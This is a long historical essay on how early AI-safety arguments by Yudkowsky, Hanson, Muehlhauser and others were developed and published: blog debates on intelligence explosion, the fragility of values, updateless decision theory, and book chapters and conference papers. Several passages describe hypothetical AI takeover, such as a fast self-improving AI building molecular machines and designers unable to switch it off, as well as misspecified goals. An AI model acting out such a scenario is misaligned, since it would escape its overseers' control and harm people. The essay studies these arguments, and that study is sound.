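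Bill Hibbard, the later critic of CFAI, had proposed in 2001 that an AI could learn values from examples, so nobody would have to write them down. His machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and would then have that recognition built in as their basic values. Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in *Magical Categories* (2008), noting that it had passed peer review and so was not a straw man. He thought such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser good enough to avoid this. The dispute is about cases outside the training examples. Many different rules can give the same results for every photograph in a collection but different results for a molecule, so greater accuracy on photographs does not by itself ensure that the AI has learned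 the rule the programmers meant.

Yudkowsky also argued that human values are fragile, which does not follow from their complexity, since a long description might survive the loss of a line. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would cost the future most of its value. Eleven days later, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, replaying the best possible experience until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that wants the feeling of discovery but does not care whether it discovers anything. He concluded that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth".

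He did not give the full argument there. He wrote that it would have taken him back through 75% of his Overcoming Bias posts, so he assumed readers knew them and "just deliver[ed] the conclusion". He added that he might write up the whole diagram some week.

Robin Hanson, who had read them all, commented that he still disagreed, and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, and referred him to four earlier posts. Another commenter objected that the central claim was not properly defined, because saying what most possible goals lead to requires some way of counting them. A third accepted that relentlessly pursuing one badly chosen goal would probably make the universe dull, but only if a single AI gained an overwhelming advantage over everything else. This was a good point,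 and it made the fragility argument depend partly on the debate about how fast AI could improve.

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) is a six-page paper in the proceedings of AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. MIRI lists it as "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", the title of a much longer version that the institute put on its own website, so a search of the proceedings for that title will not find the paper.

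None of the short paper's nine references is to the blog posts. It cites Frankena's *Ethics*, Hibbard's 2001 proposal and a message in which Hibbard defended it. It also cites Drew McDermott's 1976 essay on AI researchers who fool themselves by giving parts of their programs impressive names. For CEV it cites a later paper by Nick Tarleton rather than Yudkowsky's own document. These references connected the argument to work academics could look up, which the posts had seldom done.

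The paper's abstract is also more modest than the post, which used thought experiments about boredom to support the prediction that other futures would be nearly worthless. In the abstract, Yudkowsky left out that prediction and offered advice instead. He wrote that Friendly AI was solvable, though not simply, and that learning in detail from human values would be "a wise strategy". The longer version's title kept the stronger claim.

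The paper got nine comments on LessWrong, in a thread titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The first called it "mostly stuff we've heard before", though useful to have in one place. The most substantial objection was that any efficient system has a reason to stop repeating itself while much remains unexplored, so it will behave as if bored even if it doesn't value novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky had already replied to this in 2009, saying he expected such a system to explore for a while and then repeat the best thing it had found. The commenter thought that exploring a galaxy would take a very long time. Neither side could say how long, so the objection weakens the paper's boredom example but doesn't refute it.

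The paper at least gave outsiders something short to cite, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still cites it for the complexity of values. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his Outcome Pump post because people were wrongly citing it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to find human values hard to understand. He had meant that specifying a machine's goals takes a lot of information. A machine might predict human judgements perfectly well and still pursue other goals.

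### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson began his side of the debate in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a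 few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team with an AI should be different.

This example rested on an argument from economic history. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years since industrialization. He was willing to believe that another jump in growth was coming, perhaps when people could run copies of human brains on computers. But he thought that farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than earlier changes had, mainly because information leaked between competitors. He expected gains to keep spreading this way, so he did not think one machine would leave the rest of the world behind.

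Yudkowsky's answer relied on the feedback that Good had described. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite itself. If chip designers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, each faster chip would speed up work on the next. He also pointed to human evolution, where a fairly small change from an ape's brain had produced a species that took over the planet. An AI that reached the right threshold might come to dominate its rivals in weeks or less.

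Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson trusted general ideas, such as theories of growth and innovation, that people had tested on many past cases. Yudkowsky thought that no past case involved a mind redesigning itself, so one had to reason from causes. More historical examples could not settle the disagreement, because Hanson would count another case of gradual, shared growth in his favour, and Yudkowsky would reply that it did not involve such a mind.

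Bloggers also misread each other's words, and the book edition of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky preserves one example. On 16 November Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead, and described an innovation as "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected that his own use of the word referred to a mind's goals and behaviour, so an all-powerful AI could still be Friendly. He said the mistake suggested "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor and proposed more, many of which Hanson added to the post.

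One of Yudkowsky's additions was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for further work or changes how the competitor itself is built. This idea was at the centre of Yudkowsky's case, but Hanson was not sure he understood it. Discussion in the thread had quickly cleared up a confusion about a label but left this idea unclear, with weeks of the debate still to come.

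Yudkowsky had similar trouble over what an AI should value. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, posted on 11 December 2008, he complained that people still thought he wanted programmers to give an AI their personal philosophies. He had denied this in CEV and in more than one sequence of posts, and could not see how anyone had missed it. One explanation is that the denials were spread over so many pages that a reader could have followed him for months without seeing them, and a critic replying the next day had little time to look.

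*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* contains 55 posts from the debate and its background. Hanson wrote 27, Yudkowsky 25, Carl Shulman two and the economist James Miller one. The quick exchange brought out concrete examples and let each man respond to what the other had said. But they often replied to one part of an argument and started another, and no editor asked them to agree on a list of disputed claims. The book also includes a 57-page summary that Kaj Sotala wrote later.

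Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, wrote in a 2012 LessWrong thread that readers of the debate found "5 different ways to interpret every other paragraph" and no references with which to check anything. He overstated the lack of references, since Hanson had linked to Engelbart's 1962 report and to encyclopaedia articles. But a source for one fact does not show readers which economists have studied the general question or what they found. The complaint about ambiguity is fair, judging by the terms "unfriendly" and "recursivity", which puzzled the debaters themselves.

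Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson changed his mind. They debated in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and Yudkowsky restated his case in 2013 in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which fills about 150 pages of the book. He announced it in *New report*, where he hoped that its open problems would lead economists to do further work and mentioned a small technical mailing list for that purpose. In 2014 Hanson, quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thought machines would probably become better at nearly every mental task, but he still could not accept a "local explosion" in which one project raced ahead of everyone.

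### Decision theory in posts and comments

The work on decision theory was more collaborative. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions, given what one believes and wants. Much of the discussion started from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969.

A very good predictor shows you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. It has already made its prediction and filled the boxes. Suppose that it is right 99% of the time. Then the average winnings are:

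Take only the second box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Take both: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Under causal decision theory, actions are judged by what they cause. You should therefore take both boxes, because your action cannot change what is already in them, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the second box contains. Under evidential decision theory, actions are judged by what they are evidence for, so you should take only the second box. But this theory has odd implications in other cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. Taking up smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, so the theory implies that you shouldn't, although abstaining would do nothing to prevent cancer.

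Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. His timeless decision theory treats a choice as the result of a computation, which may run in more than one place. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by modelling your reasoning, your decision and its prediction are two results of the same computation. Under this theory, you should choose as if you were setting both, and so take one box. The gene in the smoking problem does not model your reasoning, so your choice to smoke has no such connection with it.

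He had discussed Newcomb's problem on Overcoming Bias in early 2008, but had not written the theory up. Other people were already working on related problems. According to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted one called "counterfactual mugging" on LessWrong on 19 March 2009. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid on tails. The question is whether you pay once the coin has landed tails.

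If you consider only the situation you are in, paying loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The LessWrong wiki's article *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an agent following either standard theory would agree to pay if asked in advance, then refuse when the time came. The article adds that this mattered to people working on AI because a system that expects to regret its future choices has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

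Wei Dai, a cryptographer outside the institute, proposed a solution in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. He had been posting to mailing lists, including Extropians and SL4, since 1994, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. He began the post by writing that there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing timeless decision theory soon, so he would try to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. Yudkowsky posted the main ingredients of his theory within a week, and MIRI lists his full account as a 2010 working paper.

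Dai proposed that an agent should choose the response to its observations that would do best across all the situations it might face, not just the one it observes. Such an agent therefore pays the $100 on tails. The name "updateless decision theory" came from the discussion of Dai's post, where Yudkowsky suggested separating the idea from his own and a commenter took up the suggestion.

In February 2010, Dai described a bug he had found in the first version. Suppose someone copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each wins $10 only if their choices differ. Dai's first rule found the best output for each number separately. Since A and B look equally good to either copy, both might choose A and win nothing. The corrected rule chooses a complete plan, such as "1 picks A, 2 picks B", and each copy then looks up its part.

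McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the corrected rule as a formula. Let f be a plan that assigns an output to every possible input. Let E be one way events could turn out, M(f,E) the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) how good E is. The agent works out

EU(f) = the sum, over every E, of M(f,E) × U(E)

and adopts the plan with the highest total. Only then does it look at its actual input and give the output the plan assigns. Newcomb's problem has one input and two plans, whose totals are the $990,000 and $11,000 above. The formula leaves open where M comes from. To fill it in, the agent needs to know what would happen if its own program gave an output that it may in fact never give, and nobody on LessWrong had a satisfactory account of that. The note's only references are to Dai's two posts.

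Others concentrated on explaining the idea. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post, suggests acting as though you were all your copies at once until you learn which one you are. One reader replied that he had avoided most posts on the subject because he wanted to try to work out a theory himself. Elsewhere, two commenters had to establish whether they disagreed about what the theory said or whether one had not understood the other's definition. The definition appeared in several posts, none of which was the official version.

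The theory's critics thought it judged choices by the wrong standard. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticized a successor that Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares. He argued that in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, taking both is rational because you can see that it gets you $1,000 more. People who take both usually end up poorer, he said, but only because the predictor rewards people disposed to take one. The disagreement is over whether to judge a choice by what it adds in the situation you face or by how well people who choose that way tend to do. The LessWrong writers mostly took the second view for granted, which helped them get on with the details but made it harder to persuade anyone who held the first.

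Some of this work later moved into institute papers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented two recent insights. One was "policy selection", which is choosing a complete plan, and the other was "logical counterfactuals", the unsolved problem of what would happen if a program gave a different output. An Oxford technical report, *Anthropic Decision Theory*, described its theory as a version of updateless decision theory for problems about copies and observers, and some of its footnotes link to LessWrong.

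### The ebooks of 2013 and 2015

MIRI published the debate as an ebook in September 2013, with a free licence, page numbers and a bibliography. According to the foreword, the ebook includes minor updates, corrections and additional citations. Yudkowsky's "Optimization and the Singularity" of June 2008 became "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", in keeping with the institute's own change of name.

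The book keeps comments by the authors and leaves out nearly everyone else's. When Hanson asked what would make UberTool believable, he got "lots of thoughtful answers", as he wrote the next day, but the book includes only Yudkowsky's, with a link to the rest. Readers of the book can easily miss that an audience was correcting Hanson and Yudkowsky as they argued.

*Rationality: From AI to Zombies* followed in March 2015. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote introductions to its six parts, and the editors rearranged the essays by subject. "Value is Fragile", from January 2009, now comes just before "The Gift We Give To Tomorrow", from July 2008. The new order is easier to learn from, but it no longer shows which ideas Yudkowsky already had when he wrote a given post. In the preface, he lists several large mistakes, including his failure to organise the material better.

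MIRI fairly describes the series as useful background for understanding its research. Only some of the essays concern AI, and a reader looking for the case that values are fragile still has to gather it from different parts of the book. Editing improved the order and presentation of both ebooks, but MIRI published them itself, without outside review.

### Comment threads compared with referee reports

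Blog posts had no editor to choose reviewers, so criticism came from whoever decided to comment. Sometimes the commenters were very good. Hanson, an economist who had spent years in AI research, was exceptionally well qualified to criticize a theory of runaway AI growth. Posts on decision theory were less lucky in their readers. Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem for forty years, but it was nobody's job to ask one of them to read Dai's post. Votes could not make up for this, since a beginner's vote can count for as much as a specialist's.

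The scores are also poor evidence of what readers thought at the time. "Value is Fragile" now has about 190 points, but it first appeared on Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed, so all of its votes came later, many of them probably from people who already knew it as a classic.

Journal referees are usually anonymous to the author, but the editor knows who they are and can judge whether they are competent or biased. Many LessWrong commenters used pseudonyms that hid their identities from everyone. Their comments were public, however, so other readers could correct a bad one, which rarely happens to a bad referee report. Readers could not correct votes this way, and voters did not have to give reasons, as a referee who recommends rejection normally does. In the thread on the 2011 conference paper, someone remarked that it was strange to see a comment "downvoted with no explanation". Commenters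 also always knew who had written the post, and on LessWrong it was often the site's founder.

Discussion threads gave authors feedback much faster than refereeing did, as mailing lists had. Hanson corrected his use of "unfriendly" in the same discussion in which Yudkowsky objected to it. But readers did not always find errors quickly, even when they replied fast. The bug in Dai's first theory went unnoticed for six months on a site full of people interested in that subject, and Dai eventually found it himself.

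The largest difference from refereed publishing was that a critic could not require a blog author to make changes. In the comments on "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky gave rough probabilities that evolved aliens would share certain human traits: high for something like pleasure and pain, medium for boredom and low for a sense of humour. A commenter pointed out that the supporting arguments were missing. A referee could have held up publication until he supplied them, but the post stayed as it was.

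LessWrong posts were not refereed, but Yudkowsky had the power to remove them. In July 2010 a member, Roko, used ideas from the decision theory discussions to argue that a future AI might punish people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject because he thought the idea could do harm. One member warned him that this would make Friendliness look like a joke to scholars outside the institute's circle. Journal editors can also reject papers, but they are not normally among the main contributors to the theory under discussion, as Yudkowsky was.

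## Book chapters and conference papers, 2007 to 2014

Academics rarely cite mailing lists or blog threads, so the institute needed other outlets to get scholars to take up its ideas. It began with chapters in academic books and papers at small conferences. Chapters suited Yudkowsky especially well because editors who already knew his ideas gave him room for arguments that spanned several fields, and they were more likely to send him comments than a rejection.

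Hibbard had a harder time with a conference paper on the ethics and politics of superintelligent machines, which he submitted to a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. As he recounts in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, the organisers rejected it and offered him a poster and a short abstract instead. He put a referee's report online with his answers, as *Comments 1 rebuttal*. The referee thought he had squeezed too much into his background sections on mind and ethics, and asked whether they were necessary. Hibbard replied that in such a new field he had to spell out his assumptions. Both positions were reasonable, because anyone writing about superintelligence had to introduce several subjects first, and a conference paper left little space for that.

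### "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence"

Yudkowsky had more than a hundred pages for his chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer, 2007). Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel edited the book. Goertzel had praised CFAI and later became the institute's director of research. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) also identifies him as the founder of the AGI conference series, where the institute would present several papers.

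In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky called the chapter the institute's "shot at" a general theory of intelligence. He argued that intelligence consists of many specialised parts that depend on one another, and arranged them in five levels. The lowest is code, which is like the nerve cells in a brain. Next are the senses, which pick out features of the world, and then concepts, which a mind forms from what it has sensed. Thoughts combine concepts, so someone who has never seen a triangular light bulb can still imagine one. Deliberation links thoughts to solve a problem. He ended the chapter with the advantages an AI might have over people, above all the ability to improve its own design.

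The book was still called "Real AI" when a draft came out in April 2002, and the only recorded review was on the SL4 mailing list. Yudkowsky had written that existing programming languages handled parallel computing badly. Ben Houston answered on the list that he had seen amazing things done in computational pharmacology. Goertzel discussed whether general intelligence could come from a general-purpose process such as evolution. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Patterns and intelligence* that you can apply such a process to anything, but that it usually solves only a tiny part of a problem, which AI projects then mistake for the whole.

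The book's own editor publicly challenged the argument, but there is little evidence that anything changed as a result. The abstract in Yudkowsky (2007) is almost the same as the one in the 2002 draft, except that "Part" has become "Section". The text below the abstract may have been heavily edited, but the main theory evidently did not change in the five years before publication.

### The chapters in "Global Catastrophic Risks"

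Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters. "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" was the easier one to write, since he could mostly quote the literature. It covers errors of judgement that affect how people think about rare disasters. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

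The other chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, takes up 38 pages. In an August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he had looked for major works on the subject to cite and found none.

Yudkowsky began with the danger that someone might destroy the world by mistake. Few people would do it on purpose, but someone might press a button they were sure did something else. He thought this was especially likely with AI, because people so easily believe they understand a mind. They predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same place, which works between humans because they evolved nearly the same mental machinery. If an adaptation needs ten independent genes, and half the population has each one, only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, will have the full set. A complex adaptation can therefore evolve only if its parts are already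 common, and in the end almost everyone has it.

An AI has no such history, but people still imagine it in human terms. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about "Uncomp", a computer that sensed every square centimetre of the earth at once. When people answered questions about the stories, they treated Uncomp much like a person, though another group had treated God somewhat more like one.

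Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can usefully ask what "AIs" will want, because the possible designs differ too much. He called one common error the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future will contain such cheesecakes only if it wants to bake them. People make the same mistake of treating what an AI could do as what it would do when they argue against building one because it could wipe out humanity, or for building one because it could cure diseases. Yudkowsky compared AI designers to civil engineers, who need to design one bridge that will hold a 30-ton lorry, not predict whether any random structure would. The designers would need to find one powerful system and have good reasons to believe that its effects would be beneficial.

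A common objection was that an AI able to rewrite its own code could remove any goal its programmers gave it. Yudkowsky answered, as he had in CFAI, that an AI would judge such a change by the goals it already had. An AI could still change its goals by accident, and he pointed to how chip makers avoid errors. They could not patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so an engineer guides a theorem-proving program through a proof that the design works, and a simpler program checks every step. An AI might check changes to itself in the same way, though the chapter does not work out how.

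He then divided failures into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they intended to build, but it is the wrong thing. His example was an AI programmed to bring about communism. Its programmers might sincerely expect communism to make people happier, but they would have given the AI the means as its goal instead of the end, so it could not change course on learning that the policy made people miserable.

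In a technical failure, the code does something other than what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training, then failed in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted in a note that he could find no first-hand report of this and that it might be a legend. The problem is real, though, and he thought it would be much worse with an AI that was growing more capable. A weak AI trained to value smiles can get them only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough to make billions of tiny smiling faces, the programmers may no longer be able to correct it.

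This makes the speed of improvement important. Yudkowsky compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by slowly stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each fission set off a certain average number of others, and the reaction could sustain itself once that number reached one. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 more, the series averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 improvements, and stops. If the figure is 1.0006, the series can grow without limit. Steady work by the programmers could therefore produce a sudden jump by raising the average past one.

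The analogy shows that such a jump is possible, but not where AI stands relative to the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the figure stays the same, when it might fall as the AI uses up the easy improvements. Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump was likely, but said he had no precise theory for calculating it.

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people might have very little time to react if an AI's intelligence increased suddenly. He noted that no physical law prevents a brain from running a million times faster than a human one, and that such a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. An AI that fast might find a quick way to build molecular machines and use them to rearrange whatever it liked. It could harm people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something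 else". Yudkowsky concluded that designers should not count on being able to watch the AI, switch it off or threaten it.

For the same reason, he judged plans by how many people have to cooperate. A worldwide ban on AI fails if one group breaks it. A plan that needs most, but not all, AI projects to be careful can work if AIs improve slowly, and he suggested that laws might then require researchers to report how they made their systems Friendly. But if the first AI to cross the threshold decides everything, that AI has to be Friendly, and one careful team could in principle manage it. He preferred to prepare for this case because the work would still be useful if progress was slow. He still would not argue for limits on supercomputers, but he said he would not put much effort into fighting them, so he opposed regulation less strongly than he had in CFAI.

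Much of this was already in CFAI, including the case against treating an AI as a prisoner. The chapter is easier to follow, and it supports its argument with published work in biology, psychology and computer science. Yudkowsky had also told Hibbard, in a message on 6 June 2006, that he no longer held CFAI's ideas and would want anyone who quoted it to make that clear.

The same message is the best evidence of what the editors did. They had asked Yudkowsky to quote real people who held the views he was attacking. He found this difficult because most of them had argued in conversation or by email, including on mailing lists, and he thought it unfair to judge an email written in half an hour as if it were a journal paper. So he searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage to quote and found the 2001 proposal for machines that learn to value human happiness.

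Hibbard read the draft and complained that it confused his proposal with the Army's network. He added that he had since published a better version. Yudkowsky offered him a footnote, and the August draft has one, with links to Hibbard's criticism and Yudkowsky's answer. The draft also describes Hibbard's 2004 design, in which people's agreement keeps training the machine to recognise happiness. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 quotation and his argument against it. He thanked thirteen people for comments, including Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard and both editors, and some of them disagreed with him strongly.

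### "Singularity Hypotheses" and the second version of CEV

The computer scientist Amnon Eden and the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, published by Springer. They were less closely connected with the institute. The book is cited with two dates because its website gives 2012, but the paper edition was announced there only in April 2013. According to the site, the essays were peer-reviewed. Most are followed by a short critical reply, and the last of the book's four parts is devoted to essays by sceptics.

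According to MIRI, its researchers and associates wrote four of the twenty chapters. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that human-level AI was fairly likely before 2100, that an intelligence explosion could well follow, and that the result might be disastrous or enormously beneficial, depending on whether people controlled it. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox warned against assuming that an AI would think like a human. Yudkowsky contributed a shortened version of his 2008 chapter.

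The fourth, by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, is the most useful for judging what academic publication changed, because it returns to ground Yudkowsky had covered in CEV. They titled it "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", but it was published as "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". In March 2011, in a discussion of his LessWrong post *A Brief Overview of Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser had complained that the institute was "just talking a different language" from the specialists. He could not find a detailed explanation from the institute of why the specialists' proposals would fail. He thought most of the specialist literature was of little use, but somebody had to read it to find the good parts.

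CEV seems written for people who already know the author, and Yudkowsky put a "Misleading terminology alert" near the start. Muehlhauser and Helm begin with the danger that a powerful AI might have the wrong goals, then test moral theories against it. They imagine a genie that will exactly enforce whatever moral principles you give it. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. They then use research in psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that no one can write down people's values, because those values are too complicated and people know their own too poorly.

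As a solution, they recommend "ideal preference" theories, which define what is good for people as what they would want if they were better informed and reasoned well. This is close to what Yudkowsky had called volition, but philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton had been developing such theories since at least the 1970s and 1980s. Using the philosophers' name for the idea let the institute look up known objections to it, and Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson took up some of these in a 2013 working paper, "Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV". CEV had described a procedure for the AI to follow and what to do if people's wishes conflicted, but the chapter mainly recommends a direction for further work.

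Most of this improvement seems to have come from the literature search. The abstract Muehlhauser and Helm had on the book's website in November 2011 already mentions the psychology, neuroeconomics and ideal preference theories. The final abstract makes the same argument in the same order. "A brief digression" about intelligence has become a clarification of the word, and "the Singularity" has become "an intelligence explosion or 'technological singularity'". These changes are sensible for academic readers, but small.

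Muehlhauser and Helm asked LessWrong readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*. One reader thought the draft's use of a genie was forced and would not help anyone who had missed the point without it. Others asked for specific references. Two complained that the draft ended abruptly, and one of them added that it said very little about what a solution would look like. A conscientious referee gives this sort of advice, and Muehlhauser and Helm received it before they posted a preprint in March 2012.

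Muehlhauser described the official reviews of his two chapters in a LessWrong discussion, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*. He had received "a bunch of feedback, some of it useful and some of it not". He used the useful feedback, ignored the rest, and believed this made the published chapters significantly better. Others had told him of similar experiences. He gave no examples, so it is impossible to tell which changes came from referees and which from LessWrong.

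In April 2011, Muehlhauser asked for advice in *How to offer peer review comments* because an editor wanted him to review some academic work on the singularity and he had never reviewed anything before. A commenter assumed that it was for this book, though Muehlhauser did not confirm it. Another reader told him that most referees do such a poor job that he would probably do better than 99% of them just by trying.

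### "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"

*The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), edited by the philosophers of mind Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, was a general reference work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter in it, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", therefore reached readers who were not looking for a book on the singularity.

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), begins with a hypothetical problem that does not require superintelligence. A bank uses a machine learning program to judge mortgage applications, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program never sees anyone's race. But approvals for black applicants have been falling, and a test with equally qualified applicants shows the program rejecting the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network,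 it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses addresses in poor districts. The paper argues that such programs should be open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that a person should be responsible for what the programs do.

A more general AI raises a different difficulty, because its makers could not list everything it might do and would have to check what it was trying to achieve instead. The designer of a toaster can imagine what will happen inside it, but the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves. A program limited to moves they could think of would have played no better than they did. The programmers could only expect Deep Blue's moves to lead towards a win.

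In the chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also considered what people might owe to machines. They argued that a being has some moral status if it can suffer, and full moral status if it can also reason as an adult human does. Two beings with the same abilities and experiences would count equally, whether they were made of silicon or living tissue, and whether they were designed or born. They added that this does not imply that a computer could be conscious. They discussed machines more intelligent than people, the institute's main subject, only towards the end.

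### Conference papers by newer researchers

The conferences were more useful to the institute's younger researchers than to Yudkowsky. MIRI lists nine papers from 2009 and 2010 at ECAP and AP-CAP, the European and Asia-Pacific conferences on computing and philosophy. Carl Shulman wrote or co-wrote five of them, and Yudkowsky wrote none. Most had two or more authors and a narrow topic. Shulman and Stuart Armstrong considered how a possible intelligence explosion would affect arms control, and Fox and Shulman argued that greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI benevolent. People with little or no academic record could publish a single argument this way without first writing a long treatise. Kaj Sotala, who presented a paper at ECAP in 2010, became a research fellow of the institute two years later.

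The AGI conferences were more technical. At the 2011 meeting, Yudkowsky presented his short paper on complex values, and Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that does not know which goals are correct. The agent gives each possible set of goals a probability, acts on the weighted average, and changes the probabilities as it learns. CFAI had contained a similar idea in 2001, but Dewey put it in the notation that designers of learning agents use. Hibbard published two papers at the 2012 conference. He was by then a research associate of the institute, which he had accused of contempt for democracy nine years earlier.

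### Sympathetic editors and real revisions

An obvious objection is that the editors were friends of the people they published. Goertzel worked with the institute and had founded the conferences where it presented its more technical papers. Bostrom edited Yudkowsky's two chapters, commented on at least one in draft, and later wrote another with him. A 2012 list on LessWrong classes the main chapters as peer-reviewed but does not identify the reviewers or what they asked for.

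The objection is strongest for the 2007 and 2008 books. It applies less to *Singularity Hypotheses*, because Muehlhauser submitted an abstract at a LessWrong reader's suggestion and the editors printed critics alongside the institute's authors. The editors may still have been generous in selecting chapters. "Singularity Hypotheses" (2013), a review of the book on the Bayesian Investor blog, described the papers as being of "widely varying quality" and compared several chapters to cautious versions of LessWrong.

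Sympathetic editors did sometimes improve the texts. Yudkowsky probably quoted Hibbard's article because Bostrom and Ćirković had asked for named opponents, and the quotation led to a footnote giving Hibbard's side. But nobody seems to have made Yudkowsky or Hibbard give up a central claim. Muehlhauser wrote that he and his colleagues would not bother to publish in a journal that wanted 30 hours of revisions they did not think would improve a paper. Academics whose careers depend on particular journals seldom have that choice.

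He expected a tougher response from *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, to which he and Bostrom had offered a paper. He thought the editors might reject it as too philosophical, and the paper was too short to answer all the common objections. MIRI lists only one joint paper by the two, "Why We Need Friendly AI", which appeared in 2014 in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers.

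## MIRI's mathematical technical reports, 2013 to 2015

The institute's chapters and conference papers argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they seldom posed mathematical problems. In November 2012 Yudkowsky spent a week working on one with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Christiano brought an idea for a system that could reason consistently about its own beliefs. In the April 2013 newsletter *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky's account of how the group kept proving that versions of the idea could not work, until they found one that looked as if it might.

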